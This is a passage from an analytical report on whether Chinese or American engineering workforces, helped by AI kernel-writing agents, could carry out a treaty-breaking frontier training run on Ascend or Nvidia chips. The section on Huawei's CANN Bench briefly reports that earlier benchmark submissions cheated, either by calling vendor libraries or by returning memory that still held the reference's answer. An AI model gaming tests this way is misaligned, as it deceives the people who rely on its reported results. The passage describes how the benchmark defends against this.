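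A sceptic would say that each success needed Huawei's own experts and stayed well below the frontier. Huawei did the work or was a partner in every run that certainly used Ascend chips and whose developers have published details. The group of experts may be small, since *SLAI T-Rex* and *TeleChat to Xing4* share at least three authors, though those three may have worked on the models rather than the chips. Pangu Ultra and LongCat each took about 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the 10²⁶ that people often use as shorthand for frontier training. On outside benchmarks, LongCat performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model.

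Both readings are partly right, but the need for Huawei's experts matters less in a breakout than in ordinary business, because a government that has decided to break an agreement can order Huawei to lend its best people to one project. They would be a real limit only if the government wanted several large runs at once or also needed them to keep other clusters running.

Scale is the more serious objection. A repeat of Pangu Ultra would already break the draft treaty's cap, and there is no evidence that a shortage of engineers would stop one. There is almost no evidence about runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, because no developer has published how often its cluster fails and how long it takes to recover, which matter most at that size. LongCat is the best evidence that Chinese engineers can handle tens of thousands of chips, but it relies on the company's own claims and may not involve Ascend at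 all. An analyst should therefore assume that China can do runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP on its own chips, and treat anything much larger as possible but unproven.

### Whether engineers or chips are to blame

When a training run on Ascend is slow or fails, outsiders may struggle to tell whether the cause is a shortage of skilled engineers or a weakness in the chips. This matters for a breakout because a government can train or reassign engineers within months, while developing a better chip takes years.

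The Shenzhen result is the only public result that separates the effects of hardware and software reasonably well. The type of chip and the model stayed the same while MFU almost tripled, so the open-source recipe had been losing about two-thirds of the achievable speed to software. The remaining gap between 34% and 100%, which no run closes completely, is harder to divide between the two.

The attention kernel that calculates gradients spent most of its time moving data, while the calculating units were mostly idle. It was fetching almost exactly the same data again for each neighbouring part of the text. Rewriting it to handle several parts together made it up to 24% faster. Some of what looked like slow memory was wasteful code, and nobody could have known how much before someone tried to fix it.

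A rough split is possible with Cunningham's estimates. In raw calculation, a GB300 is worth about five Ascend 950DTs, and in actual training it is worth eight to ten. The factor of five belongs to the chip, and no number of engineers can change it. The rest is a factor of

8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 to 10 ÷ 5 = 2

which covers slower communication, failures, recovery time and less efficient software. Better engineers could recover some of that, but not all, since the links between chips are hardware too. The estimates come from a model and not from measurements. They also assume software at about the standard of Huawei's own runs, and a team that used the untuned recipe for V4-Pro would have lost far more.

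It is even harder to tell whether hardware or software caused a failure. The reported explanations for R2 mixed the two, and nobody has published logs that would show which came first. The July 2026 field study of Ascend inference, *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, treats the recurring device faults as properties of the platform, yet concludes that the hardware is capable and that the main burden is the engineering needed to get correct results and keep them correct. The team saw an error message about an out-of-range memory address, which can come from a mistake in a kernel or from a defective chip.

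The chips also vary. Shan and Patel write that only a fraction of Huawei's dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, so the company sells the Ascend 950PR in many variants with different core counts and memory sizes. The slowest chips slow down the whole run. Engineers can group similar chips together, but they can't make the slow ones faster.

Meta has published the number of interruptions in its runs on Nvidia chips and how many of them came from hardware. If Huawei published the same breakdown for a run on several thousand Ascend chips, an analyst could tell how many of the failures better engineers might have prevented.

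## Counting the engineers in the United States and in China

Better engineers could recover some of the speed that Ascend clusters lose, so an analyst needs to know how many such engineers China has, and how many the United States has for its own clusters. Nobody publishes either number. Companies publish figures for much larger groups, such as everyone who has registered with a chip maker. The analyst has to narrow these down to people who program accelerators for a living, then to those who have tuned kernels or run clusters for large training runs, and finally to those who have done that on more than 10,000 chips.

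Chip makers advertise millions of registered developers, but data on engineers with more specialized experience are scarcer. Any total for engineers who have worked on runs using more than 10,000 chips is a rough estimate, based only on the names on a few papers and the number of companies that have done such runs.

### Registered developers

NVIDIA's *20 Years of CUDA* (2026) reports 6 million CUDA developers worldwide. It doesn't break the figure down by country or skill, and the total includes people in China and, presumably, students who have run a few exercises. Most CUDA users rely on ready-made kernels and never write one. Nobody knows what fraction of these developers have tuned a kernel for a frontier run. One in 10,000 would be 600 people, and one in 1,000 would be 6,000.

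Huawei's figures are even harder to use. In February 2026, a Huawei manager gave a total of 4 million developers for the company's Kunpeng and Ascend products, according to GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026). Kunpeng is Huawei's line of ordinary server processors, which have little to do with training AI. Three months later, Huawei claimed 4.15 million developers for Kunpeng alone at a developer conference, according to 张's *鲲鹏昇腾开发者大会2026在京举办 共筑Agentic AI时代算力底座* (2026). The two numbers are so close that the 4 million probably consists mostly of Kunpeng developers. Comparing it with Nvidia's 6 million would make CANN look almost as widely known as CUDA, which no other evidence supports.

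### People who program accelerators for a living

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 1.7 million software developers but has no separate category for people who program accelerators. Company head counts are a slightly narrower measure. Nvidia had about 36,000 employees in early 2025, about 27,000 of them in research and development, according to its annual report for that year. Huawei reported about 113,000 people in research and development at the end of 2024. Both research and development totals include many hardware designers, and Huawei's also includes people who work on phones and telecoms equipment.

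For Ascend there is a better source, because Huawei now develops CANN in public. A Huawei vice-president told a Beijing conference that the project had attracted 13,000 developers and more than 420 high-performance kernels by February 2026 (张, 2026, *第四届北京人工智能产业创新发展大会举办,沉浸式体验解锁AI未来生活*). *华为：昇腾已跨过生态拐点 有能力有机会构建AI新生态* (2026), a short item on the financial news site 东方财富网, reports that another Huawei manager said in September that CANN had more than 5,200 monthly active users and that developers from outside Huawei now outnumber Huawei's own. If that is also true of the monthly users, fewer than about 2,600 of them work for Huawei.

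The 5,200 is probably the most useful public number on the Ascend workforce, though it could be too high or too low. An active user may only have reported a bug or downloaded some code. On the other hand, some Huawei engineers surely work on unreleased software, and engineers at companies such as ByteDance may keep their Ascend kernels private.

### American engineers with frontier experience

The large American labs don't publish how many of their staff work on infrastructure or kernels. An analyst can still build a rough estimate from the number of companies and the size of their teams. At least seven American companies have probably trained a model on more than 10,000 chips at once: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and xAI. Meta's two papers on its cluster of 100,000 GPUs name 56 people, which suggests about 50 as a minimum per company. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took hundreds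 of people, but these included researchers, so 300 engineers seems a reasonable maximum. That gives

7 × 50 = 350 to 7 × 300 = 2,100 people

The range is wide but far below the millions that Nvidia advertises. It leaves out Nvidia's own support engineers, who work on many customers' clusters and may have seen more kinds of failure than anyone at a single lab. Some smaller cloud companies also run large clusters for the labs.

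Many of these engineers don't depend on CUDA. Google trains its Gemini models on its own accelerators, called TPUs. Anthropic uses TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs, and said in 2024 that its engineers were writing low-level kernels for Trainium. So at least three American companies have staff who have already gotten large models running well on chips without Nvidia's libraries, as China has to do with Ascend.

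Experience with TPUs and Trainium matters for an American breakout if the government wants to use every chip in the country, because these two make up a large share of the total. But engineers can't switch freely between platforms. On TPUs, a compiler generates most of the code that a CUDA engineer might tune by hand, so a TPU specialist knows a lot about splitting models among chips and perhaps less about writing kernels. The government would do better to leave each group on the hardware it knows, and it has enough of both kinds to do so.

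### Vacancies and pay in the United States

The labour-market evidence for the United States is mostly anecdotal. Orosz (2026) spoke to more than 50 hiring managers and job seekers in several countries for *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3*, an article in a newsletter read by software engineers. A recruiter at one of the very large cloud companies had 20 vacancies and could not find enough qualified engineers for distributed systems and cloud infrastructure, the jobs in the article closest to the reliability and network work on a training cluster. An Apple engineer who applied to AI companies got two offers from firms that build AI infrastructure, and a substantial rise in pay.

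The same article describes a very difficult job market for most other software engineers. One start-up in Seattle received 800 applications for a single post in three months, many from people with solid experience at large technology companies. So the shortage is in particular specialisms and at senior levels, and there are plenty of good general engineers who could learn some of the work. Hiring managers also complained that AI-written applications hide the good candidates, and said they now hire mainly through people they know. Some of the apparent shortage may therefore be a problem of finding people, which a government would not have if it could ask the labs for their staff lists.

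Job vacancies are a poor measure of the shortage of engineers a breakout would face. A company that can't fill 20 posts may already employ 500 people who do the same job on its commercial products, and in an emergency the government would want those 500.

### Foreign-born engineers and visas

According to the National Science Foundation, more than half of the computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates in the United States were born in another country. The share is probably also high among infrastructure and kernel engineers, though it may differ because many of them don't have doctorates.

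Many of these engineers come on the H-1B visa for skilled workers, and companies together can get only 85,000 new visas a year. A presidential proclamation in September 2025 added a $100,000 fee on new applications for workers outside the country, which was due to lapse after a year unless the president renewed it. In December 2025 the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule that gives higher-paid jobs better odds in the visa lottery. That should help kernel engineers at AI companies, whose salaries are among the highest in the industry.

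Visa rules affect how fast the workforce grows over several years, but they would have little effect on a breakout that lasts a year or less, because nearly all of its engineers would already live in the country. Secrecy is a more serious difficulty because American security clearances normally require citizenship. A classified project would lose its non-citizens unless the government made exceptions, and the citizens might wait months for clearance. If half of the engineers were born abroad and half of those had not become citizens, a secret project would start with three-quarters of the pool, or about 260 people at the low end of the estimate. A publicly announced project could use everyone willing to join.

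### Epoch AI's study of Chinese job postings

For China, the best independent evidence comes from job advertisements, because companies have to describe the skills they need if they want the right people to apply, even when they keep their training plans secret. For the Epoch AI study *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) collected the openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba in June 2026.

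The study gives examples of infrastructure jobs but doesn't count them. Wu and colleagues quote a ByteDance advertisement for an engineer who would use CUDA to speed up the company's software for running trained models. ByteDance also wanted someone to optimise work across different kinds of chip, and gave priority to applicants who knew Ascend or Cambricon (another Chinese brand of accelerator) and had experience with high-performance kernels and large-scale training. Both jobs are the kind that matters for a breakout. But Wu and colleagues don't publish the share of postings for infrastructure or kernel engineers, or how many mention CUDA, Ascend or CANN, and two advertisements from one company can't show whether China has a shortage of either skill.

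They cautiously conclude that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. One exception is GLM-Image, an image model that Z.ai trained entirely on domestic chips, but it has only 16 billion parameters, probably 10 to 100 times fewer than the company's largest models. Huawei says that developers have pre-trained more than 40 models on Ascend. Both claims can be true if most of those models are small.

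Several job advertisements suggest that experience with data centres is spreading beyond the largest companies. MiniMax wanted people to help build and maintain reliable data centres of its own, Moonshot was hiring staff to buy data centres and combine them with rented computing, and DeepSeek advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia. Until recently, such start-ups could leave most of this work to a cloud provider. They now compete for the same operations and reliability staff, which raises salaries at first but will give more people this experience in a few years.

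American labs advertised for engineers with at least 5.5 years of experience on average, compared with 1.6 at Chinese labs. Part of the gap comes from how the study treated advertisements that give no number. According to one note, it counted them as zero years, but according to another, it left them out unless they were for new graduates. A safer comparison uses only advertisements that give a figure, which average 5.5 years at American labs and 3.4 at Chinese labs.

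The gap in experience might mean that China has too few experienced engineers to hire, but it is weak evidence of a shortage of infrastructure engineers. Companies such as DeepSeek recruit young people on purpose, nearly 20% of the engineering openings in the study were for campus recruits, and the government pushes employers to hire graduates. The averages also cover all technical jobs, and a lab could hire new graduates for research while requiring ten years of experience from the person who runs its network. The gap does suggest that Chinese teams would have fewer people who remember how earlier generations of hardware failed.

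The study measures hiring demand rather than current staff, and only roughly, because a posting can stand for one vacancy or fifty and stays online for an unknown time. The sample also omits Meituan, China Telecom and Huawei, which probably employs more Ascend engineers than anyone else. Counting Ascend jobs only at the six companies would miss most of the people who have pre-trained large models on domestic chips.

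### Huawei's engineers and training programmes

Huawei has spent years building a workforce for Ascend. According to *Ascend* (2025), an announcement from Huawei's annual conference, the company has worked with the Ministry of Education since 2020 to put Ascend courses into university AI programmes, and in 2024 it set up research centres at leading universities. It promised developers 30,000 development boards (small computers with an Ascend chip, for learning and testing) and 1,500 petaFLOPS of computing power every year. If Huawei measures that power in 16-bit operations, it equals roughly 3,750 Ascend 910B chips. Huawei's cloud division offers more than 1,200 courses, some on CANN and on writing kernels, according to Huawei Cloud's *Empowering AI Pioneers for Industries to Build Success with Developers* (2025).

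*MWC 2026 Takeaway 2* (Towson, 2026) reports that the university programme now covers more than 100 institutions and that Huawei spends 1 billion yuan a year (about $145 million) on training people for its platforms. Towson discloses a paid relationship with Huawei, which also covered the trip, so these figures are not much more independent than the company's own. A student who took one of the first courses in 2020 could have finished a four-year degree in 2024 and now have two years of professional experience. If each of 100 universities taught 50 students a year to write a working Ascend kernel, China would gain 5,000 people with that skill annually. Very few would be ready to tune attention for a trillion-parameter model, but a breakout team could use them for the many simpler kernels.

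Engineers cannot learn to run a large cluster from a course or a development board. In May 2026 Huawei set aside computing power equal to 10,000 accelerator cards for outside developers who improve kernels and libraries. Spread over many projects, that is plenty for kernel engineers, who can do most of their work on a few chips. It is of little help to reliability and network engineers, who learn their job from faults that appear only when thousands of chips run together.

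Zuhair's *More AI Engineers Are Now Working for Huawei* reports that Huawei's software engineers also include former Nvidia employees, according to Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally. Dally gave no number, and Nvidia had a reason to say that American export limits helped Huawei, because it was campaigning against them at the time. But even a few dozen such engineers could matter a great deal, because they would know how Nvidia organises its kernel libraries and which problems took longest to solve.

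Operations staff are easier to estimate, at least roughly. Customers have deployed more than 1,000 supernodes of Ascend 910C chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A supernode is a group of accelerators on one fast network. The usual 910C version has 384 of them, so the total would be about 384,000 chips, nearly 47 times as many as China Telecom used to pre-train Xing 4. Staff already install and repair these machines. Most of the machines probably serve finished models, but the hardware work is much the same as for training, so China is unlikely to run short of people for it.

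### Vacancies and pay in China

Chinese recruitment data show a sharper shortage than the American anecdotes do. At the end of February 2026, high-performance computing engineers, the closest category to kernel and cluster work, were among the scarcest workers on the Chinese recruitment platform Maimai. There was one qualified candidate for every seven vacancies, according to China Daily's *Spring recruitment season highlights surging demand for talent in AI roles* (2026). AI job postings had risen about twelvefold in a year, and new ones offered an average of 60,738 yuan a month (about $8,800), about 26% more than technology jobs overall.

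The ratio compares people who are looking for a job on one platform with the posts that companies advertise there. It leaves out everyone who already has a job and isn't looking, so it doesn't mean that China has a seventh of the engineers it needs. Seven companies may also be trying to hire the same person for similar projects, which the government would combine into one in a breakout.

A premium of 26% is also modest for a group said to be scarce, but it is an average across all AI jobs, many of which involve building applications with existing models. The premium for a good Ascend kernel engineer could be several times larger. Pay for these engineers alone would be better evidence of scarcity than the number of vacancies, but Maimai's published figures don't report it separately.

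### Comparing the people with experience at scale

The method used for the United States also works for China, though the list of companies is less certain. ByteDance has trained on more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0 on over 50,000 domestic chips. Alibaba and two or three others may have done runs of this size without publishing details. Two to five companies with 50 to 300 engineers each would give a total of 100 to 1,500 engineers.

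The number might be zero for Ascend. The two largest runs known to have used Ascend chips, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and China Telecom's Xing 4, each used 8,192. If Meituan's chips were Ascend, one team has the experience, or perhaps two if Huawei helped. Huawei may also have done larger runs that it hasn't published.

The CANN community gives a rough guide to the number of people at the next level of experience, those who have ever tuned Ascend kernels or run Ascend clusters for large models. If between a tenth and a third of its 5,200 monthly users have done such work, there are about 500 to 1,700 of them. Huawei's 40 pre-trained models allow a crude check. If each run had ten engineers, as Meta's OPT-175B did, and no engineer worked on more than one run, about 400 people would have some experience of keeping an Ascend run going. The number would be lower if teams worked on several models and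 higher if teams were bigger.

| Group | United States | China, all chips | China, Ascend only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered developers | Unknown part of Nvidia's 6 million | Unknown part of Nvidia's 6 million, plus Huawei's | Huawei's 4 million seems to be mostly Kunpeng |
| Program accelerators for a living | No count | No count | Up to 13,000 contributors to CANN, 5,200 active each month |
| Have tuned kernels or run clusters for large training | More than 350–2,100 | More than 500–1,700 | 500–1,700 (estimate) |
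| Have done so above 10,000 chips | 350–2,100 (estimate) | 100–1,500 (estimate) | 0–300 (estimate) |

The main difference between the countries is in the bottom row. China has hundreds of people who know Ascend and probably hundreds who know very large clusters, but few if any who know both. The two groups could work together, and ByteDance's reliability engineers have methods for finding faulty machines that apply to any chip. But they would still have to learn how Ascend hardware fails, and no one could teach them how it fails at 50,000 chips if nobody has run an Ascend cluster that large.

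The number of engineers in China who have kept 100,000 chips synchronized during a training run could rise quickly. Huawei said in February that it would support a cluster of 100,000 accelerator cards in Beijing during 2026. According to Towson, its larger cluster design, with about 500,000 chips, was due for broad release at the end of the year, and construction of the first of these clusters had reportedly begun in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia and Gansu. A single large training run on any of the clusters would give a few hundred people that experience. A compute cap that came into force before such a run would keep the number near its present level, because engineers don't learn to synchronize 100,000 chips by serving users on a cluster.

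The scarce engineers are also concentrated in a few places. Wu and colleagues found that about 85% of job postings at the leading American labs were in San Francisco. Of the Chinese postings that named a place, 93% were in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, and 63% were in Beijing. The American engineers are spread over seven or more competing companies. China's Ascend specialists are probably concentrated in fewer, since Huawei took part in every run on its chips that is known in detail. This concentration makes it easier for a government to assemble a team, but China would find it much harder to replace a few dozen key people at Huawei than the United States would to replace the same number at any one lab.

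### Retraining CUDA engineers for CANN

China's CUDA engineers are its most obvious reserve for Ascend work, so how long they take to retrain matters a lot. The public evidence is indirect. Huawei's claim that a new user can run a first demonstration in two minutes covers only running an existing program. Microsoft's experience with chips early in their life is a better guide, because its engineers already knew large clusters. They needed three to four months to learn how the new chips failed, and 12 weeks to double model FLOPs utilization (MFU).

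An experienced CUDA engineer could probably write a correct Ascend kernel within a few weeks, but would probably need three to six months to write a fast one for a difficult operation. A new graduate would need longer because they would also have to learn the general principles. These figures are judgements and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Newer tools should shorten the time engineers need to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Huawei lets engineers program its newest chips in the style of CUDA. At its May 2026 conference it also presented support for Triton and TileLang, so people who learnt either language on Nvidia chips could start with a language they know.

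Retraining also takes time from the people who do the teaching. Suppose an Ascend expert spends 40% of each week for three months on two CUDA engineers. The lost work is

0.4 × 3 = 1.2 months

If each learner then works at half the expert's speed, the two add as much output as one more expert and make up the output lost to training in another 1.2 months. A little more than four months after the start, the group has produced more than it would have without the training. Retraining is therefore worthwhile if a government has eight months before its chips are ready, but if it has only three, it should keep the experts on their own work. A government that planned its breakout in advance could quietly retrain people first, and much of that retraining is happening in China anyway because companies there have commercial reasons to move to Ascend.

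### Directing engineers into one project

China has begun to treat its AI engineers as strategic assets. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that some leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad, according to a reprint in ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). Officials choose people by their importance to the country, not only by rank or employer. By September the authorities had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), which cites a later Bloomberg report. The rules don't ban travel completely, and it is unclear how many people they cover.

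Since 15 September 2026, separate border rules have allowed China to stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The government's internet regulator said that ordinary travellers had nothing to worry about.

These measures keep scarce people in the country, but they don't allow the state to move an engineer from one employer to another. The approvals also require officials to decide who is important, which would give the government part of a list if it later wanted to build a team. The people Bloomberg's sources mentioned were founders, researchers and executives, so the list may leave out the kernel and network engineers a breakout would most need. The limits could also reduce the supply of engineers, because ambitious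 young ones might go abroad before they become important enough to need permission.

To reassign engineers, the Chinese government could use its 2010 National Defence Mobilisation Law, which lets it call up civilians for support duties once it has declared a mobilisation. A public declaration would reveal a secret breakout, so the government would more likely rely on its influence over companies. It can give orders to the managers of state-owned firms such as China Telecom, and Huawei has strong reasons to cooperate. Moving engineers from private companies such as ByteDance would take more pressure, but these companies would find it very hard to refuse a request from Beijing to lend 50 people for a year.

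The American government has less power over individuals than the Chinese government does. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets presidents put government orders ahead of a company's other work, but it excludes employment contracts. Washington could require a cloud company to run a training job, and the company's engineers would do it as part of their normal work. But the government couldn't stop them from resigning, and some would probably refuse to help break an international agreement. To bring together staff from seven competitors, it would need the companies' consent, a lot of money, or both. Money would probably be easier, since the labs already outbid each other for the same people.

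This difference favours China less than it seems to. The United States could do without a single national team because several of its companies already have enough engineers and chips for the run. China has more to gain from combining its engineers, because its Ascend experts and those with experience of very large clusters mostly work for different employers. But putting them in the same building may not be enough, since DeepSeek's R2 run failed even with Huawei's engineers on site.

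## Allowing for AI that does the engineers' work

China may have only 500 to 1,700 people who have tuned Ascend kernels or run Ascend clusters for large models, but AI agents can now do some of their work. These agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results, write kernels, fix bugs and help restart failed jobs. An analyst who ignores this help will overestimate how many engineers a breakout needs. But agents cannot yet do all of the work, and they are much better at some of the engineers' jobs than at others.

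### How an AI agent writes a kernel

Writing kernels suits AI because software can check the results. PyTorch can usually supply a slow but correct version of the same operation, so a test program can run both on the same inputs, compare the outputs and time the new kernel. The AI can then try again without waiting for a person.

*CANNBot-CAKE* describes how Huawei's tool, CAKE, does this. The agent first turns a request into a fixed specification of the inputs, outputs, formulas and number formats, and writes a PyTorch version as the reference. It then writes the two programs that an Ascend kernel needs, compiles them, installs them on a machine with Ascend chips and runs the test cases. If the code doesn't compile, the agent rewrites it. If the outputs are wrong, it goes back to the specification, the reference or the way it divided the data into blocks. If the kernel is correct but slow,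 the software measures which part of the chip is slowing it down, and the agent tries several changes in parallel and starts the next round from a selection of the results.

Huawei's main example is a kernel for a new DeepSeek design, for which no official fast version existed. Over 20 rounds, the system tried 36 versions and called a language model 1,037 times. The total time on 20 test cases fell from 1,452 microseconds for the first working kernel to 776 for the final one, a 1.87-fold speedup. The final kernel still took 12.6 times as long, on average, as the theoretical minimum for the chip, though that minimum is optimistic.

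The same kernel failed 12 of its 20 official test cases when Huawei first submitted it. The agent had developed it on a chip with 48 vector cores, but the official test used one with 40, on which the two programs no longer divided the memory in the same way. The last round fixed this. A state that trained on several generations of Ascend would have to test each kernel on each generation.

### Results on Ascend

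Language models did very badly on Ascend without this loop of testing and revising. *AscendOptimizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which three models had one attempt at each kernel. They wrote working CUDA kernels 44.2% to 52.6% of the time and working Ascend kernels at most 2.1% of the time, partly because they had seen a lot of public CUDA code in training and very little for Ascend. The three models date from 2025, so today's would probably do better on the first attempt, but Huawei wrote in October 2026 that current models were still weaker on Ascend than on GPUs.

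Researchers have made up for the missing code in several ways. AscendKernelGen trains a model on worked examples and rewards it for code that runs correctly on the chip. *AscendCraft* (Wen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has the model write in a simpler language, similar to Triton, and then translate the result into Ascend C step by step. EvoKernel, the agent in *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* (2026), keeps a record of its earlier attempts and learns which are worth reusing.

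AscendOptimizer takes a fast kernel, removes one optimisation at a time and measures the result. If the kernel gets slower, the system saves the removed technique as a lesson for other kernels. *Beyond Experience* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents AscendEvolve, which instead searches a library of 236 sources, including Huawei's manuals and published kernels, whenever the agent has a specific question.

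| System | Test | Correctness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AscendKernelGen | Its own benchmark, medium difficulty | Compile rate rose from 0% to 95.5%, with ten attempts | – |
| AscendCraft | Seven categories of standard kernels | 90.4% of kernels correct | 46.2% at least match standard PyTorch |
| EvoKernel | Ascend version of a CUDA benchmark | Rose from 11% to 83% | – |
| AscendOptimizer | 101 kernels from Huawei's public library | All correct at the start | 1.21 times as fast on average |
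| AscendEvolve | CANN Bench, public cases | 69% of cases correct | Beat two rival agents on overall score |
| CAKE | CANN Bench, public and hidden cases | 100% and 98.28% of cases correct | 1.334 times as fast on average |

Most of the rows can't be compared directly because the tests differ. AscendKernelGen's figure is also weaker than it looks. A kernel can compile and still give wrong answers, and *CANN Bench* points out that many of AscendKernelGen's benchmark tasks tested each kernel on only one fixed input.

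AscendCraft gives the best idea of what an engineer still adds. It wrote two kernels for another new model design correctly on the first try, and they ran 6.6 and 3.0 times as fast as standard PyTorch. A developer then tuned them with AI help and reached up to 15.9 and 7.2 times the PyTorch speed. This tuning made each kernel up to about 2.4 times as fast as the automatic version, a larger gain than most of the systems in the table achieve over existing code.

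### Huawei's benchmark and Huawei's score

In July 2026 Huawei published CANN Bench, a benchmark of 53 operators at four levels of difficulty, from simple functions that treat each number separately to attention kernels that have to coordinate the cube and vector units. Each operator has 20 public test cases and 80 hidden ones. A kernel can score up to 20 points for compiling, 30 for correct results and 50 for speed.

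The benchmark also has to guard against cheating. On an earlier Nvidia benchmark, some submissions called Nvidia's library instead of doing the calculation, and others did nothing and returned memory that still held the reference's correct answer. CANN Bench gives no credit for speed unless it can confirm that the submitted kernel did the work on the chip. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026), a survey, argues that further progress depends on more reliable tests.

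CAKE passed all 1,060 public cases and 4,167 of the 4,240 hidden ones, and its kernels ran 1.334 times as fast on average as the baseline. But these are what Huawei calls "aggregated results", from a leaderboard snapshot of 15 October. The snapshot takes each operator's best result across three revisions of the benchmark, separately for public and hidden cases, so an operator's two scores may belong to different kernels. The figures are an upper bound on what CAKE has reached, and an engineer who ran it once on each operator should expect worse results.

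This matters less for a breakout than for a customer, since a government could also run the tool many times and keep the best kernels. Recognising the best ones is a bigger concern. All 53 operators passed every public case, but 15 failed at least one hidden case. Of the 73 failures, 33 came from the eight hardest operators. A government that ported a new model would have to write its own hidden cases, and a kernel with a rare error could damage a run for weeks before anyone noticed.

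Huawei built both the tool and the benchmark, and nine of the 11 people who wrote the CAKE paper also worked on CANN Bench. An outside test is therefore valuable, though the overlap doesn't mean the scores are wrong. Chen, Shen and colleagues, none of whom lists Huawei as an employer, ran AscendEvolve on the same 53 operators with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It got 69% of the public cases right, but only 35% on the hardest level. Some of the gap to CAKE's 100% must come from choosing the best of several results. The rest could come from Huawei's inside knowledge, a different language model or a different chip.

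The benchmark is also easier than real work. Huawei removed some of the number formats, data shapes and side functions that the production kernels must support. None of the 16 operators it lists as examples calculates gradients, and the Shenzhen team's work on DeepSeek-V4 showed how much slower gradient kernels can be.

### Results on Nvidia and other chips

Agents that write CUDA kernels have far more public code to learn from, and American companies already use them. Meta has built one, KernelEvolve, to write kernels for the different kinds of accelerator it runs.

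In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume, who leads performance engineers at the AI developer Anthropic, describes a test the company has given to more than 1,000 applicants. They have to speed up a program for an imaginary accelerator that, like an Ascend chip, makes the programmer manage its fast memory by hand. In 2025 the company's Claude Opus 4 model did better than almost all applicants within the four-hour limit, so Hume made the test harder and cut it to two hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the score of the best applicant, who had also used AI.

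Opus 4.5 needed some help with this. It passed the hiring threshold in under an hour, then stopped because it had concluded that memory speed ruled out a better result. When Hume told it what speed was possible, it found the trick it had missed. An engineer who knows roughly how fast a kernel should be can therefore get much more out of an agent, and CAKE's estimate of the theoretical minimum serves a similar purpose.

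The model's solution also improved with more computing time, from 1,579 clock cycles after two hours in a special set-up to 1,487 after 11.5 hours. The best human solution written without a time limit was still substantially faster.

Hume next tried a problem based on one of the company's difficult kernels, and the model solved that too, probably because engineers on many platforms had written about similar problems. It failed only when Hume switched to puzzles with a tiny and very unusual set of instructions. This suggests that agents will struggle most with a chip that few people have written about. But these results predate several Anthropic models, including Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

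The newer models have also done well on optimisation tasks, though the available figures are hard to interpret. Data Science Dojo, a training company, reports that Anthropic used Fable 5.1 to make GPU kernels for deep learning 2.5 times as fast. In an earlier summary, it reports that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, sped up the training of a small model by a factor of 69.61. Most of that factor must come from how slow the starting code was. A frontier run with an MFU of 40% could become at most

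1 ÷ 0.40 = 2.5 times

as fast through better engineering alone, even if its engineers removed every inefficiency.

The broadest measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively credits AI with around 80% of the increase. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The figure covers research as well as engineering, so analysts can't use it to work out how many engineers AI replaces. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year,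 which suggests that a shortage of engineers isn't stopping a leading American lab from speeding up.

### Work without a clear test

Nearly all of these results come from single kernels or small programs, where tests are quick and their results are clear. Much of the work in a large run is harder to test. For example, an agent can't try 36 versions of a repair for a rare silent error if each test takes a day on 50,000 chips.

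For example, an agent that could read all the logs and code at once might have found the cause of the rare crash in OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run sooner. But it would have needed permission to run experiments on a cluster that was busy training, and somebody would have had to decide whether the experiments were worth the lost time.

AI helps with some of these faults, as in Microsoft's automated recovery system for its new chips, but the company's engineers still needed days to diagnose each numerical problem. Similarly, Hume says Anthropic's performance engineers now spend their time on difficult debugging, system design, finding ways to check that the systems give correct results, and simplifying the code that Claude writes.

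Tuning a whole run is also hard to reduce to tuning kernels. In the Shenzhen team's first measurements, exchanging data between chips took up 52% of kernel time. If AI had made all the other kernels 1.334 times as fast, which is CAKE's average, each step would have taken

0.52 + 0.48 ÷ 1.334 = 0.88

of the original time, so training would have been about 14% faster. The team nearly tripled the speed, partly by splitting the model among the chips in a different way. An agent could suggest such a change, but the test for it is a run on many chips instead of one.

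So AI shrinks the kernel work much more than the rest of a port. Suppose that a state needs 100 new kernels and that an engineer takes four weeks to write one by hand, which makes 400 person-weeks. With agents, perhaps 90 of the kernels need only three days each of an engineer's time for checking, while the agents fail on the other ten and people write them as before:

90 × 0.6 + 10 × 4 = 94 person-weeks

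That is less than a quarter of the original work, and more than 40% of it comes from the ten kernels that the agents couldn't write. These inputs are all guesses, but the result depends far more on the share of hard kernels than on how fast the agents write the easy ones. The engineers who write those ten kernels also have to be among the best, so a state can't replace them with less experienced staff.

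These limits may not last. Anthropic, describing its own product, writes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the models helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". Moving a training system from CUDA to CANN is also a migration, though the code is far less familiar. An analyst planning for a breakout two or three years away should still probably expect agents to do much of the debugging as well.

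### Which country gains

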